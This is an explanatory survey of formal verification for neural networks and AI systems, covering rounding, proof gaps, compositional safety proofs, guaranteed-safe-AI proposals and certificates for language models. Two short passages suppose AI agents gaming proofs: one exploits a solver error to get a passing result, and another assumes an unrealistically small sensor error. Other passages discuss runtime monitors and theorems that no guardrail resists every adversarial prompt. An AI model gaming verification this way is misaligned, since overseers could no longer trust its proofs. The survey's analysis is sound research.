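Under the new rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input condition exactly. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with fixed versions of Python, ONNX and ONNX Runtime, the program that executes ONNX files. If the output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any reported proof. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample earns full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

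For example, suppose the property is that an output stays below 5, and a tool submits an input for which the reference program returns 4.99995. The exact output might be 5.00001, and another processor might return 4.99998. The property would be false in exact arithmetic but hold for this input on both machines. Fixing the software versions makes the competition's verdict repeatable, but the reference program also rounds, so its answer is no more authoritative than the other processor's. Exact arithmetic would show whether the property holds mathematically, but not what a given machine would return. A regulator can avoid the ambiguity by requiring a margin larger than any rounding error the deployed system could produce.

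### Gaps in a verified processor

Even proofs about ordinary, exactly specified software can have gaps. One example is SP1 Hypercube, a virtual RISC-V processor from Succinct Labs that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 of the processor's instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V specification. Gunton (2026) found in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that only 51 of them had complete and correct proofs.

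A standard set of compliance tests exposed the first problem. One jump instruction adds two numbers to get an address and should then set the last binary digit to zero, so that a sum of 1,001 sends the program to address 1,000. SP1 left out that step and could not process the jump. The Lean proof was valid but did not cover this case, because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4. The project had also set out to prove only that every execution SP1 accepts is correct, so a failure to accept a correct execution was outside its scope.

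An audit assisted by a language model then found errors in the proofs themselves. A copying mistake had given one theorem two contradictory assumptions, that the same flag was 0 and that it was 1, so the theorem held whatever the processor did. The specifications for four instructions that load two or four bytes from memory described loading a single byte. The theorems for those four and two other load instructions also depended on unfinished proofs, and three more instructions had no theorem.

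Succinct fixed the jump instruction in its next release, but Gunton did not attempt to update the Lean proofs. The published proofs also came with no record of which SP1 version they covered. Gunton recommends recording the exact version of the code and the specification, and rebuilding the proofs after every change to the code they cover.

### What an auditor has to record

An auditor of a neural network needs the same information, plus details of the arithmetic. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, can identify the weights. Each time the deployed program starts, it can hash its weights and compare the result with the recorded hash.

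| What to fix and record | What to do if it changes |
|---|---|
| Weights, as a hash of the network file | Repeat the proof |
| Specification, with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions | Check that every operation and condition means the same, and repeat the proof if not |
| Preprocessing code and its scaling constants | Recalculate the perturbation set at the network's input, and repeat the proof if it has grown |
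| Runtime, libraries, number format and batch size | Recalculate the limit on rounding |
| Processor model and driver | Recalculate the limit on rounding |
| Verifier version, settings and proof certificates | Keep the old certificates, which remain valid if the network and specification are the same |

The list includes batch size, the number of inputs that the program processes together, because Szász and colleagues found that it can change the order in which the program adds numbers, which can change the network's answer.

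Some updates don't require a new proof. If a proof leaves a margin of 0.026 for rounding errors and a new library can cause errors of at most 0.001, the developer only has to document the new limit. Retraining always requires a new proof, and the new network may fail a property that the old one satisfied.

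## Can proofs about a network be extended to the system around it?

A car can leave the road even if its steering network behaves exactly as verified, because a gust can push it sideways or a sensor can give the wrong position. A proof that the car stays on the road therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For a car in a crosswind, the model has to cover how the wind can change, how the car responds to steering and how large the sensor's error can be.

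Some tools analyse the network and its surroundings together by calculating every state the system could be in after one time step, then after two, and so on. According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, so they cannot prove that a car will never leave the road. Daggitt and colleagues instead divide the problem into a proof about the network and a proof about everything else.

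### Splitting the proof

Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the world model, so that W(S(N)) is the whole system. The engineer chooses a property ψ of the network alone and proves two statements:

- ψ(N) holds.
- For every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then W(S(f)) is safe.

A verifier proves the first statement from the network's weights. The engineer proves the second in a proof assistant, much as people already do for machines with hand-written controllers. The second proof doesn't refer to the weights, so it remains valid when the developer retrains the network, and the developer only has to have the first proof repeated.

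The hard part is finding ψ. If ψ is too weak, some controllers that satisfy it will be unsafe, so the second statement will be false. If it is too strong, training may never produce a network that satisfies it.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues take their steering problem from an older proof by Boyer, Green and Moore, in which a hand-written program controlled the car. The road is straight and 6 units wide, so the car is on it as long as its position is within 3 units of the centre line. At each time step, the world model applies four rules:

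- The wind changes by at most 1.
- The car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the new wind.
- The sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25.
- The controller receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and its output is added to the velocity.

The property ψ is that |controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| is less than 1.25 whenever |x₀| and |x₁| are at most 3.25.

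These numbers follow from the width of the road. Let p be the car's current position, p′ its previous position, c the controller's output and δ the next change in the wind. In the last step the car moved by p − p′, which was its velocity plus the wind. In the next step the velocity differs by c and the wind by δ, so the car moves by p − p′ + c + δ and arrives at

2p − p′ + c + δ.

The controller doesn't know p and p′, only the readings x₀ = p + e and x₁ = p′ + e′, where e and e′ are the sensor errors. In terms of the readings, the next position is

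(c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e + e′ + δ.

| Part of the next position | Largest possible size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| c + 2x₀ − x₁ | below 1.25 | ψ, proved by the verifier |
| −2e | 0.5 | assumption about the sensor |
| e′ | 0.25 | assumption about the sensor |
| δ | 1 | assumption about the wind |
| Total | below 3 | half the width of the road |

The next position is therefore on the road. The next reading is at most 0.25 further out than that position, so it is within 3.25 and ψ applies again at the following step. If the car starts on the centre line with no wind, no sideways velocity and a reading of zero, the same argument covers every later step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in the proof assistants Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

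### When the sensor errs by more

If the sensor can err by up to E, the two sensor terms, −2e and e′, can take up as much as 3E of the available space. The wind takes up 1, which leaves the controller a tolerance of 2 − 3E. The tolerance is 1.1 when E is 0.3, and 0.5 when E is 0.5. When E reaches two thirds, the tolerance is zero, so no network can satisfy the property.

Suppose a developer has verified a network for the original tolerance of 1.25, but the sensor sometimes errs by 0.3. A network that always returns x₁ − 2x₀ + 1.24 satisfies ψ. If the previous error was +0.3, the current one is −0.3 and the wind shifts by 1, this network steers the car to 3.14, which is off the road. The verifier's result is still true, but the second proof does not apply because its assumption about the sensor is false.

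The effect of the sensor's error depends on whether it changes, as well as on its size. If the error is constant, −2e + e′ equals −e, which is at most E in size instead of 3E. A sensor that always reads 0.7 too high is therefore harmless, although 0.7 is nearly three times the permitted error. The assumption that the error is at most 0.25 is simple to state and covers every pattern of errors, but it also rules out some sensors with which the car would be safe.

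Software in the car could watch for broken assumptions. It would use the readings and the controller's output to predict the next reading as 2x₀ − x₁ + c, and if the assumptions hold, the prediction is off by at most 2. A larger difference proves that the wind or the sensor error has exceeded its limit. But the software can miss a broken assumption, because a constant sensor error cancels out of the comparison. If the sensor slowly drifted to an error of 2, its readings would still match the predictions while the car drove off the road.

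The model also limits how fast the wind can change, but not how strong it can get. After 100 steps the wind could push the car sideways by 100 units per step, and in the model the car would stay on the road by moving almost as fast in the opposite direction. A real car's tyres would have lost their grip long before that. No verifier or proof assistant would detect this problem, because the model is a premise of the proof.

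The example also doesn't need machine learning, because the formula x₁ − 2x₀ satisfies ψ without using any of the tolerance. A car that finds its position with a camera would be a more realistic case for a network. Its developer would have to prove that the estimated position is never off by more than 0.25, and again define which images the camera can produce.

### How Vehicle connects the two proofs

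The proof about the car uses distances in metres, but the network takes inputs between 0 and 1. In *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, ordinary code therefore converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before the network receives it. The limit of 3.25 metres on either side becomes a range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. One of the two conditions that the verifier searches for becomes −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25, where y is the network's output. Few reviewers would recognise this as a rule about steering. If someone made a mistake in the conversion, the proofs about the car and the network could both be valid without the second establishing what the first assumes.

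The specification language Vehicle performs this conversion automatically. An engineer writes the property once, in metres, and Vehicle translates it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant. Without such a tool, engineers usually write the property three times and judge informally whether the versions agree.

The proof assistant accepts Marabou's result, ψ(N), as an assumption without checking it, so the finished proof is only as reliable as Marabou and Vehicle. The code that connects Vehicle to training and verification tools has about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can compare the network file's hash with the one it recorded during verification, but the versions for Isabelle and Imandra lack this check. Proof certificates could eventually remove the need to trust Marabou, though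 rounding in the deployed network would remain a separate problem.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car moves in separate time steps, but the amount of a drug in a patient's blood changes continuously. Daggitt and colleagues therefore also verified a simulated device that gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

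The world model treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. The blood absorbs a dose D at a rate k_a and eliminates it at a rate k_e, so after time t the dose contributes a concentration of

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (exp(−k_e t) − exp(−k_a t)).

This contribution rises to a peak at time ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. The property ψ is that the concentration when the device gives a dose, plus the new dose's peak contribution, is at most C_safe. For example, if C_safe is 20 milligrams per litre and the concentration is already 14, the new dose may add at most 6 at its peak.

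The second proof assumes that the time between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak. When the device gives a new dose, all earlier doses have therefore peaked, and their contributions can only fall. The total never exceeds the current concentration plus the new dose's peak. ψ keeps this sum below the limit, and the same argument applies to the next dose. The proof takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant.

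The peak can involve irrational numbers, which the verifier cannot represent. The specification therefore bounds the exponentials with slightly higher and lower values, and the Rocq proof confirms that the true values lie between them. One practical advantage of this method is that each tool handles the part it is suited to.

A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy ψ but leave the patient untreated. The specification also covers only adults aged 18 to 89 with temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees and weights up to 100 kilograms. The Rocq proof holds for any positive absorption and elimination rates that differ from each other, but the verifier checks the network only for particular values. Vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, the elimination rate k_e falls and every dose reaches a higher peak, so a network verified for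 the earlier value could choose a dose whose peak exceeds the limit.

### Enforcing the property while the system runs

In both examples, ordinary software could enforce ψ without any proof about the network. If an output fell outside the range from x₁ − 2x₀ − 1.24 to x₁ − 2x₀ + 1.24, the car's software could replace it with the nearer end of that range. The dosing device could reduce any dose whose peak would exceed the limit. The second half of the proof would then hold for every network, including one too large for any verifier.

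In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a related design in which the proof covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends concentrating verification on targets, such as monitors, for which a formal result contributes directly to the safety argument for the whole system.

These designs need a ψ that software can evaluate from measured quantities. A monitor can compare a dose with a concentration, but it can't check whether a camera image contains no pedestrian. If the monitor overrides the network most of the time, the developer gains little from using it.

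### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of this form for AI systems far more powerful than a steering network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that building artificial general intelligence to satisfy proved requirements is the only path that guarantees human control over it. They expect AI to do much of the work, for example by extracting the algorithm a trained network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

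Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework with three components:

| Component | Purpose | In the steering example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and what is uncertain | The four rules for wind, position, sensor and velocity |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The car stays within 3 units of the centre line |
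| Verifier | Produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model | Marabou and a proof assistant |

A specification in this framework can be probabilistic. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. Such a limit does not require certainty, but the world model must contain the right probabilities, including those of events that have never happened.

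### Missing models of physics, biology and people

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) compares the framework with structural engineers' calculations of forces and tolerances for a bridge. Engineers also rely on imperfect models, but Dickson thinks the framework goes far beyond their practice because its supporters hope to obtain very strong formal guarantees from the model. Dickson objects that nobody has complete enough models of physics, biology and human behaviour to support such guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an expert on software testing, objects on similar grounds.

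*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, which is more sympathetic to verification, similarly argues that a proof can assure us that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. A system with one very strong, verified component can therefore still have security holes. The essay nevertheless favours using proofs to strengthen important infrastructure, such as remote login software.

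Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems that provably meet specified safety criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret, against a specified class of adversaries. People can already do this, but it takes so much work that they usually attempt it only when the stakes are high. Omohundro expects AI to produce such systems and their proofs quickly and cheaply, and wants people to prepare for that.

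This reply has some force because a designer can choose a system simple enough to model instead of trying to model everything the system might affect. In Dickson's DNA example, a proof that a sequence cannot harm anyone would require a model of its effects on the human body. One commenter called this example a straw man. A more modest proof could show that a synthesis machine makes only sequences from an approved list, which requires a model of the machine but not of the body. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in their decision.

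This approach becomes difficult for some of the requirements Omohundro lists. He calls for software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals to an adversary's sensors, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. Engineers can prove that a program has no security holes of a specified kind because the program has exact rules. Proofs about cryptography usually also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For hardware, someone has to measure which signals the chip emits and decide what sensors an adversary could have. A proof about manipulation would need a description of which messages mislead which people, and nobody has one that is both precise and reliable.

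A proof restricted to a specified class of adversaries still needs a correct world model. Suppose a proof shows that no program on the same computer can read a key. An attacker who measures the chip's power consumption is outside that class, so they could read the key without contradicting the proof. The designer can enlarge the class to include this attacker, but only after someone has thought of the attack.

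### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Another goal was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's actions.

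Ammann, who directs the programme, published a revised plan in May 2026. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It also concluded that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its funding for tools but still had money to allocate for applications.

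The tools include a common language for world models that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Other teams are working on ways to store and check very large proofs, and ways for people to review what AI agents have written. The programme also plans to use neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies a property such as stability. Checking a certificate can take far less work than finding one.

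The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model can often be a description of a computer. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann wants to move to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

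Keystone, one of the funded projects, concerns the software that runs language models for many customers at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that a fault in this software could make a service unavailable or expose one customer's queries to another on the same graphics processor. Machine-checked proofs could rule out specified faults of this kind, but they would not cover what the language model writes. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study with a similar focus, on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

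This aim is much narrower than proving that an AI system will do no harm, but engineers can state it precisely. It also addresses some of the same risks, since an attacker who controls the computer can bypass any safeguard in the model.

### What cheaper proofs can and cannot fix

Keles observes that AI now writes many proofs about ordinary software, so people have gone from asking how to prove a particular property to asking what they can prove about a system. Many older objections to guaranteed safe AI were about how much work proofs take, and these are now much weaker, but others concern the premises of the proof.

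| Objection | Effect of cheaper proofs |
|---|---|
| Experts need years to write the proofs | Largely answered for ordinary software |
| The tools that produce the proofs may contain errors | Answered for results that a verified checker confirms |
| Proofs go out of date when the system or the world model changes | Partly answered, since AI can repeat the work if the property is still true |
| The network is too large to verify | Partly answered, since AI can improve verifiers and build monitors, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially |
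| The world model may be wrong | Not answered, because someone has to compare it with measurements |
| No precise model of the relevant biology or human behaviour exists | Not answered |
| People disagree about what counts as harm or acceptable risk | Not answered |

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) provides evidence for the second row. AI agents built verified checkers for the results of several kinds of logic solver, and one was as fast as the fastest unverified checker. For the Rust programs tested, the checkers removed the need to trust Z3, a widely used solver, so an agent could no longer get a passing result by exploiting an error in it. The remaining weak points were the specifications and the ordinary code that protects them from tampering.

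Producing proofs faster can also help improve a world model, though indirectly. If engineers find that the car's sensor can err by 0.3, they can repeat the proof with a tolerance of 1.1 and train a network to meet it. They could also add a limit on the tyres' grip and see whether the proof still works. When a proof took a year, few projects had time to try several models. But engineers can't use a proof assistant to find the sensor's error, and repeating the proof won't help them if they never measure it.

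AI could draft both world models and proofs, which would create a new risk. An agent asked to prove the car safe might find it easier to assume a sensor error of 0.01 than to train a better controller. The proof would be valid, and only someone who knew the sensor would notice that the assumption was wrong. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Ammann also wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable.

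## What can be proved about large language models?

The steering network in the crosswind example receives two numbers and returns one. A large language model receives a text, returns another that may be thousands of words long, and may send commands to other programs. Researchers have proved some properties of small language models, but usually by replacing the meaning of a text with something easier to measure.

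### Text, sampling and tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It is a transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A separate program, the decoder, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

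The choice of decoder affects which properties can be true. If the decoder always takes the most probable token, each prompt has one reply, so "the model never writes X" can be true. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, without excluding unlikely ones, every reply has some chance of appearing, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. "The model never writes X" is then false for every model, and a useful specification has to limit the probability of X instead.

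*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies this approach to a specialised GPT-2 that turns the description of a part into an ordered list of operations. It represents the model's possible outputs as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. It then uses the chain to calculate how often random sampling, combined with a filter, would find a correct plan that the most probable choices miss.

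Small probabilities also add up over a long reply. If each token has an independent one in 10,000 chance of starting a violation, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. If the model can use tools, a command to delete a file may be harmless or disastrous depending on the file, so a specification for such commands has to describe the computer as well as the text.

"Harmful" has no agreed formal meaning, and even narrower tasks lack a definition of success. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods in fact-checking. None formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict. A certificate about harm therefore has to rely on a substitute for a formal definition, such as another model's judgment.

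### Distances between words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Verifiers can define a perturbation set around an embedding as they do around an image, but embeddings that are close together do not necessarily have similar meanings.

Suppose a model stores "increase" as (2.0, 1.0), "decrease" as (2.1, 0.9) and "raise" as (1.2, 1.8). The L-infinity distance from "increase" is 0.1 to "decrease" but 0.8 to its synonym "raise". Any L-infinity region around "increase" that is wide enough to include "raise" also includes "decrease", so robustness over that region would require the model to treat "increase the dose" and "decrease the dose" alike. This can happen because models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often share contexts. *NLP verification*, a 2026 journal paper, calls this mismatch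 between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap.

A narrower set excludes the opposite but may contain no text besides the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allow each embedding value to change by 0.001 to 0.002, which they calculate is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A proof over such a set covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but only the original corresponds to a text someone could type.

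### Bounds on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues used these sets to study attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that set how much weight each token receives. Earlier research had identified two heads in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, that find the earlier copy of a repeated name. On 60 sentences, they tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same when every embedding value may change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but only 1 for the other. At 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads.

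The method's results for the first layer are proofs, but its results across several layers depend on an error term estimated by sampling. The method multiplies this estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, which makes an underestimate less likely but doesn't exclude it. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. On a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, whereas attacks failed to refute 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

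Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct sets that contain real rewordings. For each word, they take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. Together, the regions cover every combination of synonyms, or about 95 trillion sentences for 20 words with five choices each.

They applied this idea to interpretable replacement networks, which imitate parts of a language model using units that people can label. For GPT-2, they proved limits on how far such a network can differ from the layer it imitates. But no verifier could track the set of rewordings through the whole model, so for each layer they built a separate set from the values that reworded sentences produced there. The guarantee therefore applies to individual layers and doesn't connect a prompt to a reply.

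A better verifier would not solve the whole problem, because the specification can also be wrong. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's most probable next token changed 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be appropriate, since a different word can call for a different continuation. A specification that forbids them all is wrong for many sentences.

Long texts can also weaken the bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studied recurrent language models, an older design that reads one word at a time. As the distance between the altered word and the prediction grew from 1 to 1,024, the median certified radius shrank to between 1% and 12% of its original size in one type of model. In another type, it shrank to less than 0.004%, even with bounds more precise than intervals.

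### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes too long for most networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's internal algorithm can shorten the proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

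Studying the weights showed that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copy numbers to the output in proportion to that attention. For the input 50, 49, 20, 10, the 50 receives about 77% of the attention and the 49 nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 50. The order of the numbers in the input has almost no effect.

One proof avoids checking every input by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. From these it calculates a limit on how badly the network can do on sequences with four different numbers. Other proofs save more work by also approximating parts of the network.

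| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each figure is a lower limit on accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues prove that the calculated limit never exceeds a network's true accuracy, so a mistaken explanation of the network can only make the limit too low. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on the method, therefore treats it as a way to test explanations of networks.

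The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. Real weights deviate slightly from the algorithm that people find in them, and the deviations look like random noise. They do little damage in practice, but without a description of them, a proof must allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting overestimate of the error grows with every component the deviations pass through, and a large language model has far more components than these networks. Most of its tasks also lack a definition as clear as "the largest of four numbers".

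### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a part of the network that seems to produce it. They usually test a circuit by holding the rest of the network at fixed values and comparing outputs on sample inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most a set amount for every perturbation in a given set. They join the two into one network with a shared input so that an ordinary verifier can compare them.

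They also prove different kinds of minimality, because checking components one at a time can make removable ones seem essential. Suppose a circuit computes "x₂ xor x₁ xor x₁", where xor returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This equals x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working.

Hadad and colleagues tested only image classifiers. At the scale of GPT-2, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a single behaviour, closing quotation marks, on a declared set of prompts. It verified a component built to reproduce that behaviour rather than the mechanism GPT-2 had learned. The guarantee can't be extended to other prompts, because the component failed on a prompt outside the declared set.

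### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Most guarantees for larger models are statistical. Like ordinary test results, they come from independent samples. *Lumos* (2025) draws these samples from a stated distribution of prompts. If 297 of 300 responses are acceptable, the rate of acceptable responses over that distribution is between 97.1% and 99.8% with 95% confidence. This interval does not guarantee an acceptable response to any particular prompt.

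When a judge decides what is acceptable, its errors matter too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses labelled responses to bound how often a judge errs on new examples. The distribution of examples may include adversarial prompts and long conversations. But if the developer changes the decoder's settings, the mix of prompts or the model that writes the responses, someone has to recalculate the bound on a new labelled sample.

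A certificate is also useless if the provider or an intermediary secretly substitutes another model. Cryptographic proofs, such as those from Anthropic's FlashProve system, can expose such a substitution.

Rare failures are hard to measure by sampling. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt once in a million times, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none. The lower limit on the failure rate is then zero, which does not establish whether the model can fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the search towards harmful replies to obtain a mathematically valid lower limit above zero.

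Another approach is to add up the probabilities of possible replies. If the replies examined so far include violations with a total probability of 0.3 and acceptable replies with a total of 0.5, the true chance of a violation must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. These limits have no sampling error. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates deterministic limits for individual prompts, then samples 300 prompts per task to reach a statistical conclusion about the whole distribution. In its privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. The method counts unresolved prompts as not risky, so this figure can prove that a model has a problem but not that it is safe.

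Randomized smoothing can certify how a system behaves on prompts close to one given prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to certify that a system still detects a given harmful prompt after a limited change to its tokens. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. The tests used a million random samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

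### Three impossibility theorems

Some researchers argue that no amount of computation could provide the guarantees people want. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, start from strict definitions:

- A system is **safe** if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
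- It is an **AGI** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always stop, and a program G runs A on G's own code. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't output yes, because that would be false. G therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove it, but A can never output yes.

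The proof depends on letting people use A's safety as a premise. Without that premise, they have no proof that G stops, so A's answer of "don't know" doesn't count as a failure. The theorem limits what a safe system can answer, but doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a system is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could allow all three properties at once.

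Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether one algorithm could decide whether any given program behaves safely. Suppose such an algorithm exists, and a program that never responds counts as safe. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M and, if M stops, does something unsafe. The second program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

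Gumbau Mezquita applies the same reasoning to systems that rewrite themselves and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate. The argument requires an algorithm that works on every program, but a developer needs a proof about only one program and can design that program to make the proof possible. The 10-degree steering limit, for example, holds however often the network behind it changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as giving up generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "general" means.

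The third theorem is about guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse prohibited requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) proves that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, the proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic cannot prove or disprove some statements, and that adding axioms to settle those leaves others unsettled. Similarly, adding a rule to block one prompt that evades the guardrails leaves another that still does.

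This argument relies on language having effectively limitless ways to express a request. It applies only to models that answer some prompts, since a rule that refuses everything can't be evaded. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that evade a rule. Vassilev concludes that developers should keep searching for weaknesses, update their guardrails and limit the damage from failures, so that attacks become too expensive for most attackers.

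*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result about output filters. If no algorithm can decide which texts a policy permits, and the model can produce every text, then no filter can separate permitted from forbidden texts exactly. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Limiting the output's length removes this barrier in principle, because only finitely many texts are then possible.

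### Undecidable or merely expensive

A fixed language model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs. GPT-2, for example, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens. With a fixed decoder and a maximum reply length, a program could run the model on every prompt and check each reply against any rule a computer can evaluate. The program would eventually determine whether the model always follows the rule, so the problem is decidable. Gross and colleagues checked all 16.8 million of their inputs this way.

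Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single finite system but classes the problem as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these take exponential time.

For GPT-2, checking every prompt is as unachievable in practice as solving an undecidable problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that any sound verifier that only observes a model's answers may have to query every input, since any input it skips could be a violation. Unlike undecidability, though, the amount of computation needed can be reduced by better methods. A verifier can use the weights, or the developer can restrict the prompts to a structured set. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, checking only sequences with at most three different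 numbers reduced the computation for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### Limiting what the output can do

Ordinary software can limit a language model's actions just as it can limit a steering angle. Suppose a model handles refunds for a shop and can pay them only through a small program. The program sends money only to the card used for the order and never refunds more in total than the price. A proof that the program follows these rules holds for every prompt, reply and future model, provided the model has no other way to make payments.

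The same principle applies to AI-written software. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents wrote the code and proofs, a proof assistant or a verified checker checked them, and a person reviewed only the specifications.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists several monitors that apply explicit rules to an AI agent's actions while it runs. It notes that guarantees for large models currently cover software around the model, such as these monitors, distributions of prompts, tests, or records of actions, but not the network's own worst-case behavior.

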